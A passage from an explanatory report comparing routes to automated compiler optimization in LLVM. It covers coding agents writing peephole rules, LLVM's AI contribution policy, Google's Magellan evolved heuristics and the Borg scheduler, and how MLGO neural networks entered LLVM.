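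A correct optimization can also stall without being refused. Liao and colleagues report that one issue, which LPG generalized after a maintainer had said he didn't know how to, stayed open long after a developer had taken it on.

The maintainer objected to the missing general form, and he accepted an answer from a language model. But somebody still had to turn that answer into C++ with tests, and presumably decide whether enough programs contain the pattern. Liao and colleagues report that developers often abandon valid optimizations because generalizing them by hand takes too much work.

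Outright refusals are harder to study. *Understanding Agent-Based Patching of Compiler Missed Optimizations* (Guan, Wang and Li, 2026) excludes issues that LLVM's developers closed as "wontfix" from its test set. The other recent test of coding agents, PeepholeBench, also includes only optimizations that LLVM had merged. Both studies therefore measure whether an agent can write a rule that LLVM's developers wanted, not how often or why the developers turn rules down.

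### PeepholeBench

*Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* introduced PeepholeBench, a set of 19 tasks, in July 2026. Each task is a missed InstCombine optimization that a developer fixed after 1 September 2025, which is later than the training data of every model tested. The agent gets LLVM's source code from just before the fix, the issue report with any Alive2 examples it contains, and excerpts from the contributor guide, but not the developer's patch.

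The team tested Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.4 mini. Each model made three attempts at every task, with a two-hour limit. The team started with 270 of LLVM's test cases and made 18,673 variants by changing constants, flags, widths and uses of intermediate results. It then used Alive2 to check that the patched compiler's output was correct, and a simulator to estimate its speed.

All but one of the 228 patches compiled. The first three numeric columns in the table show the share of tasks where at least one of three attempts succeeded.

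| Model | Passed LLVM's own tests | Correct, and no slower than the original code | Also no worse than the developer's patch | Also no worse than the developer's patch, average single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 68% | 37% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 63% | 42% | 28% |
| GPT 5.4 | 32% | 79% | 37% | 23% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 32% | 68% | 26% | 19% |

The second column of figures overstates the agents' performance, because a patch that leaves a program unchanged counts as correct and no slower. The developers' patches improved 16.4% of the variants and Gemini's improved 16.5%, but those from the other three models improved about 9%.

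Most failures came from rules that were too narrow. One issue concerned code that shifts 4 right by x places and keeps only the lowest bit. In binary, 4 is 100, so the result is 1 only if x is 2, and the compiler can test whether x is 2 instead. The developer's patch covered every power of two, both kinds of right shift, and constants such as 15, whose binary digits are an unbroken run of 1s. The patch from Codex, GPT 5.4's agent, covered only powers of two and one kind of shift.

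Some patches passed LLVM's tests but made certain programs slower. In one task, the compiler should reduce "v < 0.01 or v < 1.99" to "v < 1.99". All three of Sonnet's patches passed the tests, but if the program already needed the result of "v < 1.99" elsewhere, Sonnet's rule computed the comparison again, while the developer's rule reused the first result. On two other tasks, Gemini passed LLVM's tests in two of three attempts, but none of its patches stayed correct and fast enough on all the variants.

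Wrong code was less common but more serious. Gemini produced it at least once on four tasks, GPT 5.4 on five, and GPT 5.4 mini on seven. Neither Sonnet nor the developers produced any. One way to cause such a bug is to fail to check for a flag that guarantees two numbers have the same sign. With that guarantee, the compiler may replace an unsigned comparison with a signed one. Without it, the replacement can change the result, because −1 < 1 is true for signed numbers but false for unsigned ones, where the binary digits of −1 represent the largest possible value.

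LLVM's tests also rejected good optimizations. In one case, the code being optimized added eight copies of a one-bit number. The sum is always even, so its one bit is always 0. The agents' rule returned 0 immediately, while the developer's version counted bits. The tests accepted only the developer's output. The PeepholeBench team submitted a change that gave the better rule priority, and LLVM merged it.

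The developers' own patches had faults too, making at least one variant slower than before on nine of the 19 tasks. In the case the team describes in detail, the slowdown occurred because an intermediate result was also used elsewhere. Reviewers had approved all of these patches, so they do not require a rule to be harmless in every case. The team suspects that such slowdowns rarely matter in practice, since they often persist without any user reporting them.

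### Matching what developers wanted

Guan and colleagues focused on scope. They gave agents running GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi K2.5 a set of 43 optimizations that LLVM's developers had already added, 32 of them in InstCombine.

One example takes the larger of a and 10, then subtracts 10. If a is 25 the answer is 15, and if a is 4 the answer is 0. LLVM can do the same with one operation, saturating subtraction. A patch that recognizes only the number 10 fixes the reported program, but LLVM's developers would want a rule for any constant.

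Guan and colleagues compared the programs that each agent's patch optimized with those that the developer's patch optimized. They couldn't list all the programs in either group, so they used two kinds of tests. The developer's tests, which the agents had not seen, showed whether a patch missed intended cases. New programs showed whether the agent's patch optimized cases that the developer's did not. Some of these programs came from random changes, and others from a language model that had read both patches.

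The agents often optimized the reported example, but many of their patches covered only some of the cases that the developer's patch covered, sometimes while adding others. Some patches covered everything the developer's patch did and more. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the extra cases may be worth having, and the developer's patch only approximates what LLVM's developers would accept.

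Telling the agents to generalize helped little and sometimes made the mismatch worse. Earlier LLVM pull requests helped more. Guan and colleagues gave the agent either similar past optimizations or a summary of the principles behind them, and both brought the patches closer to what developers had written. PeepholeBench's agents had read parts of the contributor guide and still wrote narrow rules. Together the two studies suggest that much of what reviewers want appears in past decisions but not in the written instructions, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage whether or not they use AI.

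### LLVM's policy on AI-assisted contributions

Under LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy*, contributors may use any tools, but they must read and review everything a language model produces before asking anyone else to review it. They always count as the author and take full responsibility for the work. They should be confident that it is good enough to justify a reviewer's time, and be able to answer questions about it. They should also label contributions that contain a substantial amount of generated material, for example with an "Assisted-by" line in the commit message. The same rules cover design proposals, bug reports and review comments.

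LLVM's policy bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without a person's approval, and automatic reviewers that post comments nobody has checked. Contributors also must not use AI to fix issues labelled "good first issue", which LLVM keeps as practice for newcomers. A maintainer who thinks a contribution breaks the policy can post a standard reply asking for more justification. If the contributor doesn't improve the contribution enough, moderators can lock the conversation.

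*Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the pull request that adopted LLVM's policy, cites an increase in "LLM-assisted nuisance contributions" during 2025. Kleckner (2026), who drafted the policy, closed the pull request on 16 January 2026, and the policy almost certainly took effect that day.

The argument for the policy is about reviewers' workload. When patches took effort to write, sending one suggested that a newcomer might stay, and maintainers often reviewed it for that reason alone. Language models make patches much easier to write but no easier to review. Under LLVM's "golden rule", the project should gain more from a contribution than it spends in reviewers' time. The policy calls unreviewed model output "extractive" because submitting it gets free work from maintainers.

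In PeepholeBench, agents given a single attempt produced a patch at least as good as the developer's on 19–28% of the tasks. At that rate, if people submitted these patches without checking them, a reviewer would have to read roughly four or five to find one that good. The agents' patches were also longer, adding a net average of 27 to 44 lines, compared with 18 for the developers' patches. Ni and Li (2026) report in *Archer* that a shortage of expert reviewers already delays changes to compilers and sometimes lets subtle bugs through. Their agent is meant to automate part of this review, but under LLVM's policy a person would have to check its comments before posting them.

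### Objections to the policy

Some developers thought the policy too weak. In *LLVM AI tool policy: start small, no slop*, the discussion of an earlier draft, one developer wanted a complete ban. He argued that AI had already used up scarce reviewing time, and that neither the author nor the reviewer could tell whether a model had copied code under an incompatible licence. He also doubted that maintainers would enforce the rules evenly, because marking a contribution as extractive amounts to an accusation. If one maintainer marked a patch and both assigned maintainers then withdrew, a colleague of the contributor could still approve it.

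Others worried that maintainers would apply the label to honest work that was large or specialized, such as support for an uncommon processor. The earlier draft also encouraged newcomers to keep their first contributions below 150 added lines, a number that Kleckner called completely arbitrary. The final version instead recommends small contributions that the contributor fully understands. A 150-line limit would have had little effect on peephole rules, since the typical PeepholeBench patch was well below it.

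In *LLVM AI tool policy: human in the loop*, one developer called the final draft too restrictive and asked for a defined way to approve automatic tools for small, repetitive maintenance jobs. Another replied that LLVM had no useful tools waiting for permission, and that the pressing problem was a surge of contributions from people who didn't understand their own patches. The Project Council later found broad support for the draft and accepted it. LLVM has since made one exception, for a bot that uses language models to maintain build files, so the first developer was right that the project would want some exceptions.

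There was less hostility to AI itself than the calls for a ban suggest. In an informal show of hands at LLVM's US developer meeting, most people at the discussion wanted to use language models to get more done, although those who attend such a session may not be typical. Popov was barely concerned about established contributors using AI to write code, because they can review the result themselves. He worried about newcomers who can't and leave that work to the reviewer.

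### How much the form of a contribution matters

For rewrite rules, usefulness and how much work is left to reviewers seem to matter more than whether a person or a machine found the rule. The contributor guide predates LLVM's AI policy, and its standard of usefulness applies equally to rules worked out by hand. The maintainer who accepted LPG's generalization judged the rule on its merits. The main exception is the licensing objection, which would apply even to a useful patch that its author had checked thoroughly.

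Form still matters because it affects how much work a reviewer has to do. LLVM's policy gives an Alive2 proof as an example of strong evidence that a contribution is valuable and correct. But a proof shows only that a rule is correct, and proofs are becoming easier to produce. In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write proofs for an automatic proof checker. Their tool gave a verified answer for 147 of 148 transformations, including rules that hold at every integer width, which Alive2 cannot prove. If such tools spread, contributors will be able to submit far more rules that are proven correct, and reviewers will have to spend more of their time deciding which are worth keeping.

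## What happened when both routes were tried on the same decision?

Google has tried both routes for deciding which function calls to inline to make programs smaller. MLGO's network had been in production for years when two people who work on it, Mircea Trofin and Aiden Grossman, joined a search for ordinary C++ code that could do the same job. That project, Magellan, has a language model write heuristics and keeps the ones that perform best in tests. The project's paper, *Magellan* (January 2026), has eight authors from Google, Google DeepMind and Cornell University.

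### How Magellan searches for a heuristic

In 2003, Mark Stephenson and colleagues used genetic programming to evolve better priority functions, the formulas a compiler uses to rank its options. Genetic programming starts with a pool of small programs, changes some at random, combines parts of others, and keeps those that score best. Magellan is built on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that works in a similar way but uses a language model to propose the changes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explain in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that earlier researchers had to hand-design the operations for changing programs, which were difficult to design and could miss important features of the problem.

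Engineers first mark the part of a source file that Magellan may edit. Each round then has four steps:

1. The language model writes a new heuristic. Its instructions are to leave the important numbers adjustable, as command-line flags for the compiler.
2. Magellan rebuilds the compiler with the new heuristic, compiles a large program, and measures the program's size or speed.
3. An autotuner, a tool that searches for good numerical settings, tries other values for the flags and measures each one.
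4. AlphaEvolve receives the best score and the logs, then picks promising heuristics for the language model to change in the next round.

A language model can propose a bonus for calls with constant arguments, but it has little basis for choosing between a bonus of 40 and one of 68. The autotuner can measure which works better. It also works faster, because changing a flag doesn't require rebuilding the compiler.

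Without the autotuner, over 65% of the candidates for a complete inlining heuristic were invalid. With it, the figure fell to 13%. This doesn't mean that the language model made fewer mistakes. The autotuner tried ten settings for each heuristic, and each setting counted as a candidate. Suppose 65 of 100 heuristics still fail and each failure counts once. The other 35 produce 350 valid candidates, so the invalid share is

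$$\frac{65}{65+350}\approx 16\%$$

which is already close to 13%. The real benefit was time. With the autotuner, Magellan reached a saving of more than 5% in about five hours.

### Inlining for size

The team started with inlining for size because file size can be measured exactly and a network already made the same decision. They ran both main experiments on an internal Google search application, started from a rule that never inlined anything, and measured savings against LLVM's standard heuristic.

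In one experiment, the evolved code replaced the network and used the same interface to the compiler. It received 38 ready-made numbers about each call and returned yes or no. After a day and a half of evolution, the code made the application 4.27% smaller than LLVM's heuristic did.

In the other experiment, the code received the call itself and could use LLVM's functions to examine the surrounding program. The language model had to find which functions to use, so this search began badly and produced many failures. But it kept improving after the feature-based search had levelled off, and reached 5.23% in the same time without the autotuner.

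As with MLGO, the compiler checked legality first, so a poor heuristic could not make the compiled program wrong in either experiment.

The code from the second experiment has 143 lines, not counting comments and blank lines, while LLVM's heuristic has 2,115. This comparison favors the evolved code because LLVM's heuristic has to serve people who want fast programs and people who want small ones. The Magellan team acknowledges that a policy with the same scope as LLVM's might be longer, and that short code isn't necessarily easy to maintain.

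### What the evolved code does

The paper prints the whole policy for size. Shortened, and without its rules for frequently used functions and mismatched types, it amounts to this:

```cpp
bool shouldInline(const Call &C) {
  if (C.Instructions < 10) return true;
  if (C.CalleeHasOneUse && C.Instructions <= 150) return true;
  if (C.TouchesNoMemory && C.Weighted < 150) return true;
  if (C.OnlyReadsMemory && C.Weighted < 75) return true;

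  int Limit = C.OptimizeForSize ? 5 : 25;
  if (C.CalleeHasOneUse) Limit += 80;
  if (C.CalleeBlocks > 5) Limit -= 5;
  Limit += 7 * C.Arguments + 10 * C.ConstantArguments;
  return C.Weighted < Limit;
}
```

`Weighted` is an instruction count in which each call or branch counts as three and each memory access, division or floating-point calculation counts as two. Most other instructions count as one.

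Suppose a function has 20 instructions with a weighted count of 30, writes to memory, and takes two arguments. The program calls it from several places, and the programmer wants the program to be small. The inlining limit starts at 5 and the two arguments raise it to 19, so the compiler doesn't inline an ordinary call. If one argument is a constant, the limit is 29, which is still too low. If both are constants, the limit is 39 and the compiler inlines the call. Raising the limit for constants is sound because they often let later passes delete much of the copied code.

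Like the invented condition in the first section, the policy doesn't check whether code in another file can call a function before applying the generous limit for functions with one use. The omission may have done little harm in the experiment, because the team measured the finished program, and the linker (the tool that joins the compiled files) can discard functions that nothing calls.

The seven points for each argument are also odd. The original code gives them as a bonus when an argument's type exactly matches what the function expects, which the paper describes as a sign that the code will simplify. But LLVM normally requires the types to match, so almost every argument earns the bonus and the penalties for mismatches rarely apply. A reviewer would probably ask for a simpler rule, and might also want to remove the comments that call several of the rules a "Crazy Idea".

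### The comparison with the network

The team compared its best evolved code for reducing program size with the network that Google was using at the time. On four snapshots of the search application taken a month apart, the evolved code reduced size by 5.75% to 5.95%, slightly more than the network did. Across more than ten production programs, the evolved code reduced size by 8.79% on average, compared with 8.52% for the network, and did better on most of the programs.

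The difference is small. A 100 MB program would shrink to 91.21 MB with the code and 91.48 MB with the network. This is good evidence that readable code can match a network at this task, but weak evidence that it is better.

The network was also about two years old, and the team had not retrained it, which put it at a disadvantage in the comparison. But it still saved 8.52% at that age, far beyond the three months tested in 2021, so it doesn't need frequent retraining.

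A newer network might have beaten Magellan's code. In VenkataKeerthy's experiment, even the smallest gain from adding IR2Vec was larger than the difference between Magellan's code and the old network, although the two comparisons used different programs and settings.

The two policies also learned from different measurements. Magellan's score was the size of the application after linking. The network's trainers had measured each compiled file separately, which misses anything the linker later removes. They then tuned the network further on a relevant internal program. Some of Magellan's small lead could therefore come from a better measurement rather than from writing the policy as code.

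Access to more information probably mattered too. On the search application, the evolved code limited to the 38 ready-made numbers saved 4.27%. If the network was only slightly behind the best evolved code on the same application, it must have saved more than that. So the evolved code seems to have done worse than the network when given the kind of input a network uses, and to have caught up only when it could examine the program freely. The measurements come from different dates, so this comparison is only suggestive.

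The 143 printed lines may also not be the exact policy that the team compared with the network. For that comparison, the team used the best policy from its experiments, and autotuning had produced further gains. But the printed code has fixed constants instead of adjustable flags, so it probably came from the search without autotuning.

All of these programs belong to Google, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements. But they can use the published code to test the printed policy on public programs, which would show whether it works outside Google.

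### Inlining for speed

MLGO has no production network that inlines for speed. In their October 2025 talk on *Magellan*, the team explained that data-centre performance is difficult to model well enough to reward a network during training. Magellan avoids this by running the finished program and measuring its performance, but each measurement takes much longer than checking a file's size.

The test program was clang, and the baseline was already highly optimized, with link-time optimization and a profile from an earlier run. Magellan again started by inlining nothing, which according to the talk made clang's performance 33% worse.

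With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search recovered most of that loss but levelled off 2.4% below LLVM's heuristic after 60 rounds, each with 40 settings from the autotuner. The team then tried the newer Gemini 3 Pro from the same starting point, but after 100 rounds and about a week, it still hadn't beaten LLVM's heuristic. Finally, they started Gemini 3 Pro from the best heuristic that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written, and it reached a speedup of 0.61%.

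In the earlier talk, the result was 0.2% below LLVM's heuristic, compared with 2.4% in the paper for the same model. The two figures probably come from different runs, which would make a single search a not very reliable guide to what the method can achieve. The final success also depended on people recognizing that the search was stuck and choosing a better starting point.

The evolved rule adds up a cost for the called function and inlines the call if the cost is below a limit. Most instructions cost 1, a direct call costs 13, and an indirect call, whose target the compiler doesn't know, costs 26. For most calls the limit is

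$$\text{limit}=(200+68a+12d+97v)\times h$$

Here a is the number of constant arguments, and d is the number of loops around the call, capped at three. The value v is 1 if the function uses vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, and 0 otherwise. The multiplier h is 10 for calls the rule treats as frequent and 1 for the rest. If the caller has more than 9,207 instructions, the limit falls by 21%.

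A function with 600 ordinary instructions and 20 direct calls costs 600 + 20 × 13 = 860. If there are no constants, loops or vector instructions, the limit is 2,000 for a frequent call and 200 for any other. The compiler therefore inlines the function only where the call is frequent.

A call counts as "frequent" if it runs more than one-eighth as often as the function that contains it. This threshold is loose, since any call outside a branch passes, even in a function that runs only once when the program starts. The rule mostly separates ordinary calls from those in rarely used branches, and does not identify the calls that matter most to the whole program.

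The autotuner set two constants to the maximum allowed, with a starting limit of 200 (from a range of 10 to 200) and a multiplier of 10 (from a range of 1 to 10). The vector bonus ended at 97 out of a possible 100. Best values at or near the edge of a range suggest that the range was too narrow, so another search with wider ranges might do better.

The policy subtracts 22 from the limit when a function calls itself, but this constant has no effect because the surrounding code has already rejected every such call. The autotuner still spent time choosing it. Anyone who reads C++ could find the constant, and a reviewer could remove it safely, but its equivalent in a table of weights would be impossible to spot.

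A more serious limitation is that the 0.61% gain may be specific to clang. Magellan developed the policy by compiling and timing clang, then reported the gain on clang. The paper gives results for other programs in its size experiments, but not for speed.

### Register allocation

For register allocation, the two routes addressed different decisions. Brevdo and colleagues trained a network to choose which value to evict from a register. Magellan targeted the order in which the allocator handles values. LLVM gives each value a priority, and the allocator handles the highest-priority value next.

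Magellan tested its rules on a large search workload. The initial version performed 0.55% worse than LLVM's heuristic, and the search reduced this loss to 0.15%. The winning rule gives every value the same priority, so the allocator handles them in the order they arrive.

Taken literally, this result is a small loss, half the size of the smallest gain that Google reported for its eviction network, though the paper describes it as matching the human-designed heuristic. Few companies would accept that loss on a large fleet just to simplify the code. But the experiment showed that a complicated priority formula contributes very little on this workload, which LLVM's developers might find useful even if they never merge the new rule.

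### Does the same code suit different programs?

A follow-up project, *AI-PROPELLER* (Ananda, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence on this question. It used Magellan for code layout, the arrangement of a program's instructions in memory. A processor runs code faster when the instructions it uses together are stored near each other. Propeller, Google's layout tool, already rearranges the blocks within each function. The new version can also split functions into several pieces and put pieces of different functions side by side.

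Most of the evolved change comes down to three numbers:

| Setting | Existing layout | Evolved for clang | Tuned for Google Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence of blocks the tool may split | 0 | 213 | 53 |
| Largest forward distance it considers, in bytes | 1,024 | 3,059 | 2,074 |
| Largest backward distance it considers, in bytes | 680 | 1,159 | 1,423 |

Magellan also changed how the tool orders the finished sequences, because the old block numbers had meaning only within one function. Together, the changes made clang 1.6% faster than it was with the existing layout. When the team forced the blocks of each function back together, the gain fell to about 0.3%, so most of the gain came from mixing blocks from different functions.

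The clang settings, which the team developed on 100 source files, also worked on clang's full build of about 3,000. They helped two database programs, LevelDB and Redis, but made no difference on Google Search. The team had to run the autotuner again on Search, and the new settings improved performance by 0.23% over the layout already in production.

Fixed code can therefore need retuning, much as a model needs retraining. The code stayed readable and only three numbers changed, but finding those numbers required many careful measurements. For the original search, the team ran 1,200 trials over 2.7 days on machines with a locked clock speed and several processor features switched off. Without these precautions, random variation could easily have hidden such small gains.

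In the layout project, a policy developed on clang had no effect on one of Google's most important workloads. The inlining policy behind the 0.61% result might not help that workload either.

It is still uncertain how the resources needed for a search compare with those needed to train a network. In the October talk, the Magellan team listed as an advantage that a search could come close to the best known results with a few hundred samples, but they also said that AlphaEvolve seemed to need many more samples than neural methods. In the paper, they leave open when evolving code is preferable to training a network.

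### Has Google shipped any of the evolved compiler code?

Google has not published anything showing an evolved inlining heuristic in production or merged into LLVM, although the team had presented easy deployment as one of the method's main advantages. In the October talk, they called the policy for size "Production Ready" and said that it could go into LLVM with minimal manual work. The talk's abstract, LLVM's *Toward Evolvable Compilers* (2025), mentions plans to upstream the results.

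A week later, Hongzheng Chen, the first author of the Magellan paper, opened a pull request proposing a new opt-in mode for LLVM's inliner (*Add EvolutionInlineAdvisor*, Chen, 2025). The proposed code has a marked area where a system such as AlphaEvolve could write a heuristic, but it contains no evolved heuristic. Until a heuristic is added, the new mode declines every optional inlining decision, and the accompanying test checks that nothing gets inlined.

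Chen promised a fuller proposal later. Trofin (mtrofin) asked for a note in the code that the new mode should eventually share its legality checks with the mode for neural networks. It is unclear whether LLVM's developers merged this empty framework. If they did, it would help researchers run their own searches but give ordinary users nothing new.

In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had "provided insights" for compiler strategies that reduced the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%. That figure is probably the 8.79% average from the Magellan tests. The wording could mean that Google shipped the evolved code, that engineers used ideas from it elsewhere, or only that the tests went well. The layout project's results for Search also leave deployment unclear, since Ananda and colleagues compare their version with the deployed one but do not report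 replacing it.

Meanwhile, Chrome on mobile devices, Fuchsia and Google's search app for Android were still using MLGO's neural network for inlining in production, according to the October talk. Trofin has kept working on the training tools. An undated commit log hosted by Fuchsia includes his additions for training by imitation and by evolution strategies.

A gain of 0.27 percentage points might not justify replacing a working model, even with code that is easier to read. The case for evolved code would be stronger for a decision that has no network yet, such as inlining for speed, but the evidence of a gain there is more limited.

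### The scheduling heuristic that did ship

Readable code from AlphaEvolve is already in production outside compilers. Borg, the system that runs Google's data centres, decides which machine runs each job. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has free processor time, no further job can use that time. Google calls such leftover capacity "stranded".

For each machine that could run a job, Borg calculates a score. Let c be the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's heuristic is

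$$\text{score}=-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score, although it also considers other objectives. The two fractions add up to 2 if c and m are equal and to more if they differ. The formula therefore favours machines on which the job would use processor capacity and memory in balance.

Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 GB of memory, and three machines have room:

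| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | c | m | Score | Left after the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 | 4 processors, 16 GB |
| B | 8 | 128 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.88 | 4 processors, 112 GB |
| C | 16 | 20 GB | 0.25 | 0.8 | −4.56 | 12 processors, 4 GB |

Machine A gets the job and could run another identical one afterwards. Machine C would have 12 processors left but only 4 GB of memory, so much of its processing power could go unused. The terms c and m also favour machines with more free capacity overall. A fourth machine with 16 free processors and 64 GB of free memory would score −2.5 and get the job instead.

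The formula can't assign a job to a machine that can't run it, because Borg has already excluded those machines. Google's engineers therefore had to test only whether the new scores were better. LLVM separates legality from profitability in the same way.

AlphaEvolve started from the heuristic Borg was using and measured each new version in a simulator based on past workloads. Engineers then tested the result on recent data that AlphaEvolve had not seen. After it beat the existing heuristic, they deployed it in all of Google's data centres, where measurements agreed with the simulator's results. Novikov and colleagues report that the new heuristic recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. By May 2025 it had been in production for more than a year, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

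Novikov and colleagues also explain why Google chose code over deep reinforcement learning, which would have put a trained network in the scheduler. They say the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, which matters in a system that every Google service depends on. This is the clearest published case of Google choosing readable code over a network for a production decision.

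The paper reports no results for the reinforcement-learning alternative, however, and does not describe how far anyone had developed it. The 0.7% figure compares the new code with the old heuristic, so it doesn't measure how much performance Google would have gained or lost by using a network instead. The choice may also have been easy because the winning formula was so short. Hundreds of lines of evolved code would have been harder to understand, which would have reduced some of the advantages of using code.

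## Why does reviewed code meet less resistance than an embedded model?

Google chose code over a neural network for Borg partly because code is easier to debug and predict, and LLVM engineers have given similar reasons. Yet MLGO's networks got into LLVM about as quickly as AlphaDev's routines got into libc++. After the merge, the two approaches differ in who gets the optimization by default and who can maintain it.

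### Measuring resistance

Resistance could mean a slow review, a feature that stays switched off, a lack of users outside the team that made it, or a later revert. The table lists what is known about each.

| | Proposal to merge | In a standard build | Known users | Later reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLGO inlining | About 11 weeks (2020) | Off | Google, for Fuchsia, Chrome on Android and cloud software | Model files removed from LLVM in 2021 |
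| MLGO register allocation | About 10 weeks (2021–22) | Off | Google, for services such as Search and Bigtable | None known |
| AlphaDev's sorting routines | About 11 weeks (2022) | On | Everyone who sorts ordinary numbers with libc++ | A clean-up of the surrounding code reverted and then restored in 2024 |
| Rewrite rules linked to Souper | Not known | On | Everyone who compiles with optimization in LLVM or Visual C++ | Not known |

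The merge times are almost the same. For register allocation, the time is measured from *[RFC] MLGO Regalloc* on 9 November 2021 to the commit *[MLGO] ML Regalloc Eviction Advisor* (2022) in January. The patches may still have received different levels of scrutiny. Louis Dionne, who had no part in AlphaDev, approved the sorting patch. The inlining network was accepted by davidxl, evidently David Li, one of Trofin's colleagues on MLGO. Trofin was also asking for a smaller change, since nobody who ignored the network would notice it.

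The two routes differ most in their default settings, but LLVM's developers haven't refused to turn a network on by default. Trofin proposed an optional feature from the start, and there is no sign that anyone has formally asked them to enable one for everybody.

User counts mostly reflect which optimizations are on by default. People who sort numbers with libc++ get AlphaDev's routines without choosing them, and most have probably never heard of them. MLGO has to be turned on, though a project can do that for all its developers, as Fuchsia did by making the learned inliner the default in its own build. The agenda of *[LLVM-DEV'25] LLVM ♥ ML Workshop* (2025) lists a talk by a developer called DataCorrupted on what "we learned using MLGO for size optimization". There may be another serious user behind that talk, but its title isn't enough to confirm it.

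There is too little evidence on rewrite rules to compare the resistance they met with the resistance to embedded models. One developer recalled seven LLVM commits linked to Souper but didn't say how long each took or how many other suggestions were not adopted. The rules in Visual C++ are better documented, but a Microsoft engineer helped develop them, so the developers didn't have to persuade a project of strangers.

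### What happened to the weights

Replies to Trofin's April 2020 proposal dealt with build options and with how well the results would carry over to other programs. The argument about weights came on 9 June, when he submitted the network itself in *[llvm] Release-mode ML InlineAdvisor* (2020). The first reviewer to reply called this "problematic" because almost everything in LLVM's source was in a form that people could read. The reviewer noted that LLVM already contained a table for some processors that a separate program had calculated in advance, but would expect instructions for regenerating such a file.

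In the same review, Friedman (2020) said that a binary file might be acceptable if the format was standard, since LLVM's documentation already included image files. He was more concerned about "an opaque matrix of coefficients nobody can reproduce". Before LLVM accepted a model, he wanted the training tool to be committed and somebody to independently reproduce the model with it.

Trofin agreed with the aim but planned to merge the patch first, then release the training tools in a separate repository and look for a text format. He argued that the delay would not harm anyone because the feature was optional. The patch was in LLVM by 24 June, before anyone had met Friedman's conditions.

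Friedman's concern turned out to be reasonable. Later that year a developer named Amir tried to open the published models, just to look at the network's layers, and kept getting errors with several versions of TensorFlow. The version specified in Google's build script was no longer available to download. He eventually succeeded with an ordinary TensorFlow release, and Google's team updated the script.

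The inlining model's files stayed in LLVM for about a year. In *Remove ML inlining model artifacts* (June 2021), Hegna proposed deleting them because they were "not conducive to being stored in git", LLVM's version control system. Hegna merged the deletion a week later. LLVM kept the interface and now generates stand-in models for its tests.

Hegna removed the model and asked Trofin to review the change. Both worked at Google, so other developers did not force the model out. Still, the removed file was the one Friedman had objected to. LLVM's developers have accepted code that can run an inlining network, but they no longer keep a trained one in the project.

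### Correctness and determinism

For inlining, the risk of wrong code explains little of why an embedded model meets more resistance than reviewed code, because the compiler rules out illegal choices before it runs MLGO's neural network. Rewrite rules are riskier, since a faulty rule can make a program compute wrong answers, yet LLVM's developers merge them all the time and leave them on by default.

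A new policy can expose existing bugs. Doerfert, Hosek and colleagues discussed their experience with the networks in a 2022 panel, *Machine Learning Guided Optimizations (MLGO) in LLVM*. One panellist, Aiden Grossman, had trained a register-allocation policy on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and uncovered several previously unknown bugs in the compiler and linker while doing so. A policy that makes unusual choices produces code that later stages have rarely had to handle. A new heuristic in C++ could do the same, so the risk comes from changing the policy, whatever its form.

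Determinism explains even less of the difference in resistance. In the lecture *ML Guided Optimizations (‘MLGO’)*, Trofin says a compiler must be deterministic, timely and correct, and calls these requirements "antithetic" to machine learning. But a released model has fixed weights, so the same compiler with the same flags and input produces a bit-for-bit identical file, and ordinary C++ code offers no stronger guarantee.

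Fixed weights don't make a model's next version predictable. A new model may produce a different decision for any call in any program, which matters more for repair than for determinism.

### Outside software and missing tools

Reviewed code adds no dependencies to the compiler, whereas an embedded model needs software to turn it into machine code, which in LLVM has meant TensorFlow. This dependency caused problems from the first review. Blaikie (2020), in *[llvm] Machine Learned policy for inlining -Oz*, found that Trofin's revised patch still scattered conditional code across the build files and the source.

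Google's own engineers ran into similar problems. Doerfert and colleagues listed several lessons, including the difficulty of tracking an ML framework's many dependencies, checking their licences, and linking everything into a single program, as some compiler vendors require. In *The Next 700 ML-Enabled Compiler Optimizations*, VenkataKeerthy, Jain and colleagues (2023) also name independence from any one framework, practical deployment, and transparency for users as concerns.

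Dependencies explain well why the networks are off by default, since LLVM's developers could hardly require everyone who builds the compiler to install TensorFlow. They explain less well why so few organizations turn the networks on, because a company that badly wanted its programs to be 3% smaller could install one more package.

LLVM's developers are already removing this obstacle. In a 2025 documentation patch, *[docs][mlgo] Document custom builds*, they announced a move from TensorFlow's compiler to EmitC, a part of LLVM that generates C++. Build settings for the new method appear in the diff of *Implement `execle`*, an otherwise unrelated pull request from August 2026, but the diff doesn't show whether they had been merged.

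Moving the software into LLVM has also drawn objections. Rapaport (2025), in *[mlir][EmitC]Add a Reflection Map to a Class*, reviewing one of the patches, asked why a transformation that seemed specific to MLGO belonged in the shared code. He suggested a wider discussion if its developers thought many EmitC users would benefit. The move also gives LLVM's developers more code to maintain, and most of them don't use the networks.

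Training tools are separate from build tools. In April 2020, Trofin told LLVM's developers that Google's training system relied on proprietary software, and Google later released a public version. *RFC: Upstreaming elements of the MLGO tooling* proposed moving another piece into LLVM, the scripts that collect LLVM IR files from a project's build. These scripts depend closely on compiler flags but not on any ML framework, so it made sense to keep them with the compiler. The rest of the training system and Google's internal training programs stayed outside LLVM.

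The reviewers of AlphaDev's sorting patch couldn't rerun the search either, and they concentrated on data types, comparators and tests. They didn't need AlphaDev because they could judge the C++ by reading and running it, and could change it in a text editor. Keeping the search tools outside the project is therefore a problem only if people need them to maintain the result.

### Repairing one bad inlining choice

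Suppose a user reports that a program built for small size has grown by 30,000 bytes. The compiler has inlined a short logging function at 500 places, and each copy takes 60 bytes more than the call it replaced.

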